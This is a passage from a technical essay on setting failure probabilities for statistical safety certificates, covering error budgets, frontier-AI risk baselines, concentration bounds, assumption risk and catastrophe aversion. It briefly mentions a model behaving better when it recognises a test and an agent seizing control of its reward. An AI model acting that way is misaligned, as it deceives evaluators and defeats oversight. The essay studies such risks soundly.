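A hundred deployments would then gain 45 units on average, despite about five failures. As the number of deployments grows, the average gain per deployment is likely to get closer to 0.45 units.

If the first failure ends the series, perhaps by bankrupting the company, no later successes can offset the loss, and on average only 19 successes come before it. Even a series with no planned end then gains an average of 19 units from its successes and loses 10 from the failure, for a net gain of 9. If the final failure loses 1,000 units instead, the average net loss is 981.

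The strongest reason to use a total budget is that a company may not survive a failure. A company planning 100 deployments at a constant δ of 0.05 has a 0.6% chance of completing them all without one. If it divides a total of 0.05 among them, the chance is at least 95%. It will reject more good products, but it won't depend on later gains to make up for a failure.

When errors are recoverable, Feng and colleagues propose limiting the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements. A company regains some of its error budget whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark. If every change raises or lowers performance by one unit, keeping the ratio below one half means the current version is no worse than the original. They recommend this approach when the aim is to improve on average and occasional drops are tolerable.

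Many errors are only partly recoverable. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer can often restore an earlier version of a program but may not recover the resources or opportunities already lost. An error can also be recoverable for one party and irreversible for another. A hospital can replace a bad dosing policy, but that doesn't help a patient who died because of it. The hospital therefore shouldn't treat an error as recoverable just because its own deployments will continue.

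### Who holds the budget

If ten developers each stay within a lifetime budget of 0.05, the chance that at least one issues a false certificate can be as high as 40% if their errors are independent, and 50% otherwise. Separate budgets may be acceptable if a failure harms only that developer's customers, who can take their business elsewhere. If a failure would harm everybody, the public bears the total risk, so someone needs to set a total budget and divide it among the developers. Any division will favour somebody. For example, equal shares reward a company for splitting itself in two, and shares based on current sales favour established firms.

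*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each company, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. This limits the rate of harm and is not a δ, so the number of accidents it allows grows with the amount of flying.

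Developers of the most capable AI systems have no total risk limit to divide among deployments. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems, and reports that no developer had explicitly set one. In a later review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

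Many developers instead consider marginal risk, the risk a new system adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. They describe the concern that a shifting baseline could let total risk rise undetected, a "boiling frog" dynamic. If each company may release a system 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, and each uses the full allowance, the 25th release will be more than ten times as risky as the riskiest system at the start.

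Feng and colleagues simulated a similar drift in medical software. Their standard allowed an update to be up to five percentage points worse than the current version on one of two accuracy measures if it was better on the other. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. After 20 such updates, both would be 12.5 points lower, even though every update met the standard. A smaller δ can't prevent this, because none of the certificates is false. Feng and colleagues prevented the drift by comparing each update with every version approved before it.

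*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that marginal risk is usually the better measure when AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But it also warns that if companies count the expected risk from competitors' systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework allowed the company to justify deployment by citing marginal risk relative to competitors.

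A fixed baseline, such as the level of risk before a certain date, would stop the standard from drifting. European transport regulators require a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Even then, the total can rise as the number of systems grows, so someone still has to add up the risks. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether the traditional methods of adding them up are suitable for AI, where the total might have to combine cyberattacks, discrimination and the loss of public trust.

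## What a smaller delta costs, and how small it can credibly be

Spreading an error budget over a long series of deployments can leave a single deployment with a δ of about three in a million. The stakes calculation gave a δ of a few in a billion when a failure could do enormous harm. With a δ this small, the margin may be only twice as wide as before, or hundreds of times as wide, depending on what the evaluator knows about the possible losses. However small δ is, the bound can still be false because one of its assumptions is wrong.

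### How quickly the margin grows

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to √ln(1/δ). Lowering δ from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ makes the margin √(13.8/3.0) ≈ 2.1 times as wide, and restoring the original width takes 4.6 times as many trials. Both increases are small relative to the 50,000-fold reduction in δ, but the evaluator has to know the range of the rewards to compute the margin.

An evaluator who doesn't know the range may still know the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a margin of

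σ / √(nδ)

The same reduction in δ now makes the margin √50,000 ≈ 224 times as wide, and undoing this would take 50,000 times as many trials. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that this is essentially the best possible margin for an ordinary average when we know only that the variance σ² is finite.

To see why, suppose an option pays σ√(n/δ) with probability δ/n and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is about σ. The chance of seeing the large payment at least once in n trials is about δ, and a single one raises the average by σ/√(nδ), which equals Chebyshev's margin. With 1,000 trials, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the large payment is about 31,600, and one of them raises the average from 0 to 31.6.

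A different estimate avoids most of this cost. The median-of-means method splits the trials into k equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. A freak payment can ruin the average of its own block but hardly moves the median. The proof has three steps:

1. Each block has n/k trials. By Chebyshev's inequality, its average misses the true mean by more than 2σ√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4.
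2. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−k/8).
3. Setting exp(−k/8) equal to δ gives k = 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, and the margin becomes σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

So δ is back inside a logarithm, although the evaluator still knows nothing about the range. The table gives the margins for 1,000 trials with σ = 0.5, the largest standard deviation a reward between 0 and 1 can have.

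| δ | Hoeffding, rewards from 0 to 1 | Chebyshev | Median-of-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.071 | 0.155 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.158 | 0.192 |
| 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.50 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.083 | 15.8 | 0.332 |

The median-of-means bound has a large constant, so it is tighter than Chebyshev's only when δ is below about 0.006. At a conventional level such as 0.05, median-of-means would be a poor choice.

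Median-of-means also needs at least one trial per block. At δ = 10⁻⁶ it uses 111 blocks, and with one trial in each, the margin is 2σ. Reducing the margin to a tenth of σ takes about 44,000 trials. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, cite versions that work with n trials for any δ down to e^(1−n/2). They also prove that, for the kinds of distribution they study, the smallest workable δ can't shrink much faster than exponentially as n grows. In practice, ln(1/δ) has to be small compared with n.

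A better estimator cannot remove the ln(1/δ) term. Suppose two options each return 0 on 98.7% of trials, and on the rest one gains c and the other loses c. With probability about 2 × 10⁻⁶, 1,000 trials of either option all return 0. Any method must then give the same estimate for both options, so it is wrong by at least 0.013c for one of them. For at least one option, the method has an error this large with probability of about 10⁻⁶ or more. Lugosi and Mendelson use this kind of argument to prove that every estimator has, for some distribution, an error of at least σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability δ or more.

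Median-of-means has two practical drawbacks. The first is that the number of blocks depends on δ, so an evaluator who publishes bounds for several values of δ has to publish a separate estimate for each. Devroye and colleagues prove that no single estimate can achieve the logarithmic margin at every δ if the variance is finite but otherwise unknown. The second is that the margin contains σ, so the evaluator has to know σ or an upper bound on it in advance.

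If the variance is infinite, the margin shrinks more slowly as trials are added. For some such distributions it shrinks with the cube root of the number of trials, so halving it takes eight times as many trials, rather than the four times needed when the variance is finite.

### The range trap

Hoeffding's bound is cheap in δ, but it can be very expensive in the size of the worst loss. Suppose a delivery robot's reward runs from 0 to 1, and the evaluator wants the reward to include a loss of size L when the robot hits someone. The range is now 1 + L, and the margin is

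(1 + L) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With L = 1,000, 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05, including the accident raises the margin from 0.039 to 38.7, so a robot with a perfect record would get a lower bound of −37.7. That is a 1,001-fold increase, whereas lowering δ to 10⁻⁶ would about double the margin. Reducing the margin to 0.039 again would take about a billion trials. A controller in GS and colleagues' navigation task lost 300 points because of the same problem.

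The earlier calculation that weighed the margin against δL avoided this by leaving the accident out of the reward, so L affected the margin only through the logarithm of δ. But that calculation bounded delivery speed, and a true bound on delivery speed doesn't limit how often the robot hits people.

It's usually better to give accidents their own bound. If the robot had no accidents in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its accident rate at δ = 0.05 is about 0.003, so the expected loss from accidents is at most about 3 per use, which is still large but far smaller than 38.7. About 77,000 trials without an accident would reduce the bound on expected loss to 0.039. With a separate bound, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to L instead of L².

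Median-of-means has the same problem. A loss of 1,000 that happens once in 10,000 uses raises σ from at most 0.5 to about 10. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 trials won't include such a loss, and an evaluator who estimates σ from those trials will then make the margin about 20 times too narrow.

### How many clean trials a small delta takes

A similar calculation gives the length of a clean test record. An option whose true harm rate equals the tolerance p\* gets through n independent trials without harm with probability (1 − p\*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and taking logarithms gives

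n = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p\*)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p\*

The approximation works when p\* is small. Making δ a hundred times smaller adds 4.6/p\* trials, while making p\* a hundred times smaller multiplies the total number of trials by a hundred.

The table's last column repeats Kaur's figures for evidence of 100 to 1 (a likelihood ratio of 0.01). In that column, p\* is the harm rate of an unsafe model, and an acceptable model does harm half as often.

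| p\* | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10⁻⁶ | Likelihood ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 1,375 | 915 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 | 9,204 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 | 92,097 |

Requiring a likelihood ratio of 0.01 takes about twice as many trials here as requiring a δ of 0.01. δ depends only on the probability that an unsafe model would pass, while the likelihood ratio divides that probability by the probability that an acceptable model would pass. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 1% has a 1% chance of getting through 459 prompts cleanly, and an acceptable model with a rate of 0.5% has a 10% chance, so a clean run favours the acceptable model by only ten to one.

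A likelihood ratio of 0.01 and a δ of 0.01 require the same number of clean prompts only if an acceptable model never does harm. If an acceptable model's harm rate were 0.9% instead of 0.5%, the likelihood ratio would require about 4,560 clean prompts, while the δ would still require 459.

These figures treat every prompt as an independent trial. But test prompts often come in families written from the same template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family is likely to refuse the others. Kaur's rough correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent prompts, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a test needs about 1,020 prompts to match the 299 independent prompts in the first row.

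A more searching test can support a small δ with far fewer trials. Suppose a team of expert attackers would get a harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time. Six independent teams would then all fail with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Kaur uses 90% as an illustration and says the real figure should come from trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The success rate could be lower if the model under test recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better. At 50%, all six teams would fail 1.6% of the time, and the evaluator's δ would be too small by a factor of about 16,000.

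### An agent that defers when it is unsure

A pessimistic rule abstains when the data are insufficient, and a smaller δ makes it abstain more often. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an extreme case of this, an idealized learning agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human operator. They want the agent to avoid disasters its designers can't describe in advance.

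The agent starts with a large collection of models of how the world works, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. A parameter β between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, then finds the policy with the best worst case across the selected models. With β = 0.95, it ignores only the least probable models, which together have less than 5% of the probability.

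To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if the best worst-case value the agent can achieve is zero, the lowest possible reward.

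The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as some particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, at any time in its life, is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model. The whole denominator is the prior probability of a "doom" model, which is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

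As long as E hasn't happened, the doom model and the true model make the same predictions, so the evidence can't favour one over the other. While the agent still considers the doom model, the worst case for any action that causes E is zero, so the agent will choose something else or defer. The guarantee can fail only if the doom model becomes so improbable that the agent drops it, and the theorem limits the chance of that.

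The guaranteed δ can therefore be much larger than 1 − β. Suppose the doom model starts with a probability of one in a million. With β = 0.99, the formula gives an upper bound of 10,000 on the failure probability, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Reaching δ = 0.05 would take β = 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model becomes more probable before the agent takes over. But this doesn't change c_E, the ratio of the doom model's probability to the true model's. That ratio is smaller for events that take a more complicated description, so guarding against complicated disasters still requires a β extremely close to 1.

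The theorem also assumes that the true model is in the agent's collection, and it guarantees people protection from E only if the mentor never causes E. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They don't prove how long this takes, and nobody could run the agent with a rich collection of models because the calculations would be far too large.

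In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2020) also has doubts about the agent's usefulness: "It is not clear to me how useful the agent would be" at a level of pessimism that people could trust. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and he expects that it would be less likely to outperform humans. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah takes this to mean that a safe enough agent might always defer. The theorem rules that out for any β below 1, but an agent that deferred for a thousand years would be no more useful than one that always deferred.

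The paper's hopeful argument is that an agent with β = 0.99 could still outperform people, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. Cohen also thinks that a much lower β than the theorem requires would stop the agent from actions like seizing control of its own reward. Both arguments are informal, and neither gives a δ that an evaluator could certify.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe a later design without β. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible. It maximizes its expected reward, and a mentor takes over whenever the predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent thinks permanent disaster has probability q, the predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 1,000, a q of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over.

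This design uses the range trap on purpose. The agent is never the first to cause E, provided L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize E and C is an unspecified constant. Ten more bits of description therefore require an L about a thousand times as large. Ebtekar and Cohen's proven limit on the expected number of these safety handovers is proportional to L, so it grows by the same factor. They say experiments will have to show whether anyone can tune the agent to be both safe and useful. The agent also avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it may refuse to do anything much better than its mentors can.

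### When every bound is vacuous

The same problem arises with ordinary datasets. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) studies how to pick the best of several policies using records from a different policy. Usually, a record counts for more if the new policy would have chosen the recorded action more often than the old policy did. When the policies differ a lot, a few records carry most of the weight. In one simulated problem, 10,000 records were worth only about 655 records from the new policy.

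They compared their lower bound with several others on eight real datasets, using δ = 0.01. On two of the datasets, with 5,620 and 6,435 records, every interval was vacuous, meaning that it ruled out nothing. They therefore raised δ to 0.05 for those two, according to a footnote, "to obtain exploitable results." At 0.05, the policies chosen with their bound had an average reward of 0.91 on both datasets, while two of the other bounds were still vacuous.

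This did little harm in a comparison of methods, because Kuzborskij and colleagues measured the chosen policies on separate test data. In a hospital, choosing δ after seeing the result could turn a refusal into an approval.

One rival bound relied on Chebyshev's inequality, so its margin grew roughly with 1/√δ. It was vacuous on seven of the eight datasets.

Another method, empirical likelihood, gave lower bounds very close to the true value. But its guarantee holds only as the number of records goes to infinity, and in the simulated problem with 10,000 records its coverage fell below 1 − δ when δ was small. Over 100 repetitions, the lower bounds from the other methods never exceeded the true value at any δ, but none was tight. An evaluator who chooses a method because it still gives approvals at a small δ may therefore end up with one whose bounds fail more often than δ allows.

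Simulation can't do much to check a tiny δ. Showing with 95% confidence that a method gives a false bound at most once in a million datasets would take about three million simulated datasets with no false bounds. Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of data in the simulation. The case for a tiny δ has to come from a proof, and proofs can contain mistakes. Kuzborskij and colleagues report that an earlier version of their paper had an error in the proof of its main bound, which they have since corrected.

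### The probability that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the report's argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it flawed, and these cases don't overlap, so

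P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Each term is the probability of the case multiplied by the probability of catastrophe in that case:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The report gives only P(X|A), which is 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

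P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The probability is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

In general, a flaw can also mean that the risk is lower than reported, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But when the reported probability is as low as one in a billion, almost any value for the risk in the flawed case will be higher.

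They also admit that their argument might be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that the one-in-a-billion figure should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million.

The hard part is estimating P(¬A). Ord and colleagues collect evidence from several fields:

- One study of a large database of medical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. It estimated that this would rise to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
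- Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1–2% of the time, even though they know that a mistake could kill someone.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.
- Audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%.

None of these figures is a direct estimate for a safety certificate. Nurses work under more time pressure than statisticians, many rounding errors don't matter, and a theorem that hundreds of people have checked, such as Hoeffding's, is much less likely to be wrong than a new one. But journals retract only some of the papers with serious flaws. Ord and colleagues suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. Even at one per ten thousand, an argument with 30 steps, like one they examine for the safety of a particle collider,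 has a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

They separate errors in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. For a lower confidence bound, the theory is the theorem and its proof. The calculation includes the code and the copying of formulas. Thomas and colleagues' conference paper, for example, printed a limit as 2δ instead of kδ.

The weakest part of most certificates is probably the statistical model, which includes the assumptions that trials are independent and that test conditions match real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Attackers' prompts might be closer to the tests, but there was no large public collection of them to compare. If nothing links the test prompts to those the system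 will receive in use, a clean test puts no limit on the harm rate in use.

### Where lowering delta stops helping

The same formula applies to a certificate. Let X mean that the certificate is false, so P(X|A) is at most δ. P(¬A) is the assumption risk, the probability that the assumptions or calculations behind the bound are wrong. Suppose this risk is 1% and a flawed argument leads to a false certificate half the time. The probability of a false certificate is then at most 0.99δ + 0.005.

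| δ | Limit on the probability of a false certificate | Trials, relative to δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.60% | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.50% | 4.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.50% | 6.9 |

The last column gives the number of trials needed to keep Hoeffding's margin the same. Going from a δ of 0.05 to 0.001 takes 2.3 times as many trials and removes about nine tenths of the total risk. Going on to 10⁻⁶ doubles the number of trials again but lowers the total risk only from 0.60% to 0.50%. In this example, an evaluator might reasonably stop at a δ of about 0.0005, a tenth of the 0.005 risk from flawed arguments, because even a δ of zero would then reduce the total risk by only about 9%.

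If the number of trials stays the same, a smaller δ widens the margin, which can help a little when the argument is flawed. With 1,000 trials, reducing δ from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ widens the margin by 0.044, which may cover the difference if the option's success rate is 0.03 lower in real use than in testing. But an evaluator who expects such a drop should subtract an explicit allowance for it, because the extra width shrinks as trials accumulate and the drop may not.

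The total δ for the decision is the figure to compare with the assumption risk. A rule that compares a million options may give each one a share of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and it needs shares that small to keep the total at 0.05. A flaw such as unrepresentative test data usually affects all the bounds together, so it adds to the total risk of failure only once.

The calculation of δ from the stakes also ignores assumption risk. For a failure that loses a million units, the best δ was 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the expected loss from false bounds appeared to be 0.0025 units. If flawed arguments lead to false bounds 0.5% of the time, the expected loss is about 5,000 units. The calculation still trades the margin against δ correctly, but it leaves out nearly all of the expected loss from false bounds.

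### Reducing the assumption risk

Any argument for a low probability might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion shrinks the gap, because the conclusion loses its support only if both arguments are flawed. The remaining gap can be acceptable if P(X|¬A) P(¬A) is small enough for the stakes.

Suppose two teams each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, and the evaluator approves an option only if both certify it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both analyses are flawed is 0.01%. With the same one-half chance of a false certificate as before, flawed arguments contribute 0.005% to the risk instead of 0.5%. A δ of 0.0005 (0.05%) would then be the larger part of the risk, so it would make sense to lower it to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

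The gain depends heavily on how independent the teams are. If one in ten of each team's mistakes is one that both would make, perhaps because they use the same patient records, the chance that both are flawed is about 0.11%. Flawed arguments then contribute about 0.05%, ten times as much as with independent teams. Two teams that run the same code on the same data will mostly catch copying errors. A team that collects its own data in another hospital, or uses a method with different assumptions, costs more but can also catch mistakes in the model.

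Ord and colleagues also recommend appointing a separate team to argue that the danger is real, and checking the argument's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. A company might predict the rate of minor collisions from the same model it uses to certify its robots against fatal ones. If the robots then have three times as many minor collisions as predicted, the company has good reason to distrust the certificate, whatever its δ.

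## Whether any delta can express aversion to catastrophe

A certificate for a delivery robot can be false because accidents are slightly more common than the company calculated, or because the robot has a fault that will eventually kill many people. The failure probability δ limits the chance of a false certificate without distinguishing between these cases. Someone who dreads the second much more than the first might try to express that by choosing a very small δ, but whether this can work depends on what they want to avoid.

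### Two senses of catastrophe aversion

In the weaker sense, being averse to catastrophe means counting every loss in proportion to its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people then matters as much as the certainty of killing one. In the stronger sense, it means treating one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, first formally defined the stronger sense, for risks that kill either a fixed number of people or nobody. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, extended the definition to any two risks with the same expected number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out, a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the other, and a neutral person has no preference. By this definition, someone who is averse only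 in the weaker sense is neutral.

A simple way to quantify aversion to catastrophe is to count an accident with d deaths as d^γ. Setting γ to 1 represents neutrality, and a higher γ represents aversion. With γ = 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich cite, compares three problems that each have an expected toll of 200 lives. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would give priority to the third, because he thinks losing most of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

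Keeney showed that aversion to catastrophe conflicts with fairness. Suppose one person faces a 20% risk of death and another faces none. There is a 20% chance of one death and no chance of two. If they share the danger equally, with independent risks of 10% each, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that both die. Anyone who prefers to share the danger for the sake of fairness accepts a more catastrophic risk.

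Surveys suggest that most people aren't averse to catastrophe in the stronger sense. In a study of the London Underground that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 67% of 222 respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. In another study, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce accidents that kill one person than accidents that kill 300.

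There is some contrary evidence. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with independent risks for everyone. In the version with 100 people, each would face a 1% risk, which gives a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death, but in a later replication 42 of 53 chose the independent risks.

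All these questions were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about how people would weigh the loss of a city or of humanity. Still, an organization that gives extra weight to large accidents can't assume that the public agrees.

### Equal bounds and unequal disasters

Suppose two factories make warehouse controllers, and 5% of each factory's controllers have a fault that inspectors can't detect. A sound controller from either factory is worth 0.8. A faulty one from the first factory is worth 0.7, and a faulty one from the second loses a million. For a controller picked at random from either factory, 0.8 is a lower bound that holds with 95% probability, so a pessimistic rule scores the two factories equally. Their expected values are

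first factory: 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.795

second factory: 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1,000,000 ≈ −49,999

A smaller δ doesn't solve this. Let a fraction δ of the controllers be faulty, and let a faulty one from the second factory lose M. The bound is still 0.8 for both factories, but the second factory's expected value is lower by δ(M + 0.7). For any fixed δ above zero, this difference is larger than any chosen gap G if M is larger than G/δ. With δ = 10⁻⁹, for example, a loss of 10¹⁵ produces a gap of a million.

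Bounds computed from data have the same weakness, because coverage measures only how often a bound is false. For example, a useless procedure could ignore the data, report 0.8 with probability δ, and otherwise report the lowest possible value. Its bound would be false at most a fraction δ of the time for every option, including one that loses a million.

Practical bounds are much better than this when their assumptions hold. With 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the lower bound is too high by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Bad luck in sampling is therefore very unlikely to cause a large error if the rewards have a known, narrow range. Large errors are more likely to come from a false assumption or from a harm that the reward leaves out.

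Once the means are known, no δ can express the stronger kind of aversion to catastrophe. Suppose option C pays 0.8 every time, while option D pays 1 except that once in five million uses, on average, it loses a million. Both have a mean of about 0.8. As data accumulate, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks to zero, so both lower bounds approach 0.8 whatever δ is. A person with the stronger aversion would still prefer C.

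With a realistic amount of data, the rule might even prefer D. There is a 99.98% chance that 1,000 trials of D won't include the disaster. If they don't, every trial pays 1, and an evaluator who assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 computes a bound of 0.961 at δ = 0.05 and 0.917 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Both are above C's true value. An evaluator who includes the possible loss of a million in the range falls into the range trap and gets a bound of about −39,000.

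Lowering δ mainly makes the rule avoid options with little data. In the earlier example with 1,000 trials of A and 20 of B, lowering δ switched the choice from B to A, and it would have done so even if only A could kill someone.

### Letting delta fall with the loss

The best case for using δ to express aversion is to choose a smaller δ when more is at stake. If a false bound could cost at most L, and the decision-maker will accept an expected loss of at most c from false bounds, then

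δ ≤ c/L

is enough, because the expected loss is at most δL. This handles the two factories. A fault costs 0.1 at the first factory and about a million at the second, so with c = 0.05 the buyer can use a δ of up to 0.5 for the first and only 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the second. The 5% fault rate is well over the second limit. The buyer can no longer use 0.8 as the second factory's bound and has to use −1,000,000.

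The table gives the largest allowed δ when c is one expected death. In the last column, L deaths count as L^1.2, which expresses the stronger kind of aversion.

| Deaths if the bound is false (L) | δ with deaths counted equally | δ with γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |

The formula gives sensible results, but c and γ express the aversion to catastrophe, rather than δ. The choice of δ also depends on L, which describes the danger and which someone has to supply. Two organizations with the same attitude will therefore choose very different values of δ if one could kill 1,000 people and the other could kill everyone.

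The formula also leaves out what is lost through caution, unlike the earlier calculation, which weighed the margin against δL. It doesn't limit the harm that can occur even when the certificate is true.

When L includes all of humanity, the formula requires a δ of around 10⁻¹⁰. The assumption risk is almost always far larger than that, so the actual expected loss could be much more than c.

As δ goes to zero, the set of plausible models grows until it includes every model that the data haven't strictly ruled out, and the rule picks the option with the best worst case. With Hoeffding's bound, B's score falls to zero, the lowest possible reward, at a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. A's score doesn't reach zero until δ is about 10⁻³¹³, because A had more trials. Below that, the two options tie at zero and the rule gives no reason to approve either.

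The rule therefore usually abstains, which is a good way to avoid a catastrophe only if the existing policy can't cause one. For example, a hospital that refuses every new treatment during an epidemic still risks a catastrophe.

### The collider dispute

In 1999, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter made of three kinds of quark instead of the usual two. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

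Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the rate of supernovae to put an upper bound on the risk that RHIC would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years, sometimes much as gold nuclei would at RHIC. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have drifted into the gas that forms stars and destroyed those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets caused no more than half of them. On that assumption, the chance that a collision would produce a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

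"Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?" describes its limit on the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) as "a safe and stringent upper bound" and concludes that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as large as this bound allows, running RHIC for that long would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, with a 63% chance of at least one.

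Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the world's population at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that the US government would never have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, so the evidence from the stars wasn't enough to justify starting it. He says De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population.

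Kent's multiplication requires only the weaker sense of catastrophe aversion. He also thought that killing N people at once is at least N times as bad as killing one, which makes the risk as bad as 120 certain deaths or worse. Most of the Underground respondents would have disagreed, but few of them seem likely to apply the same view to the end of the world.

He then compared the bound with British policy on radiation. For nuclear waste sites, the National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year, for events that might typically kill about five people. Scaling that limit to six billion deaths gives

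10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

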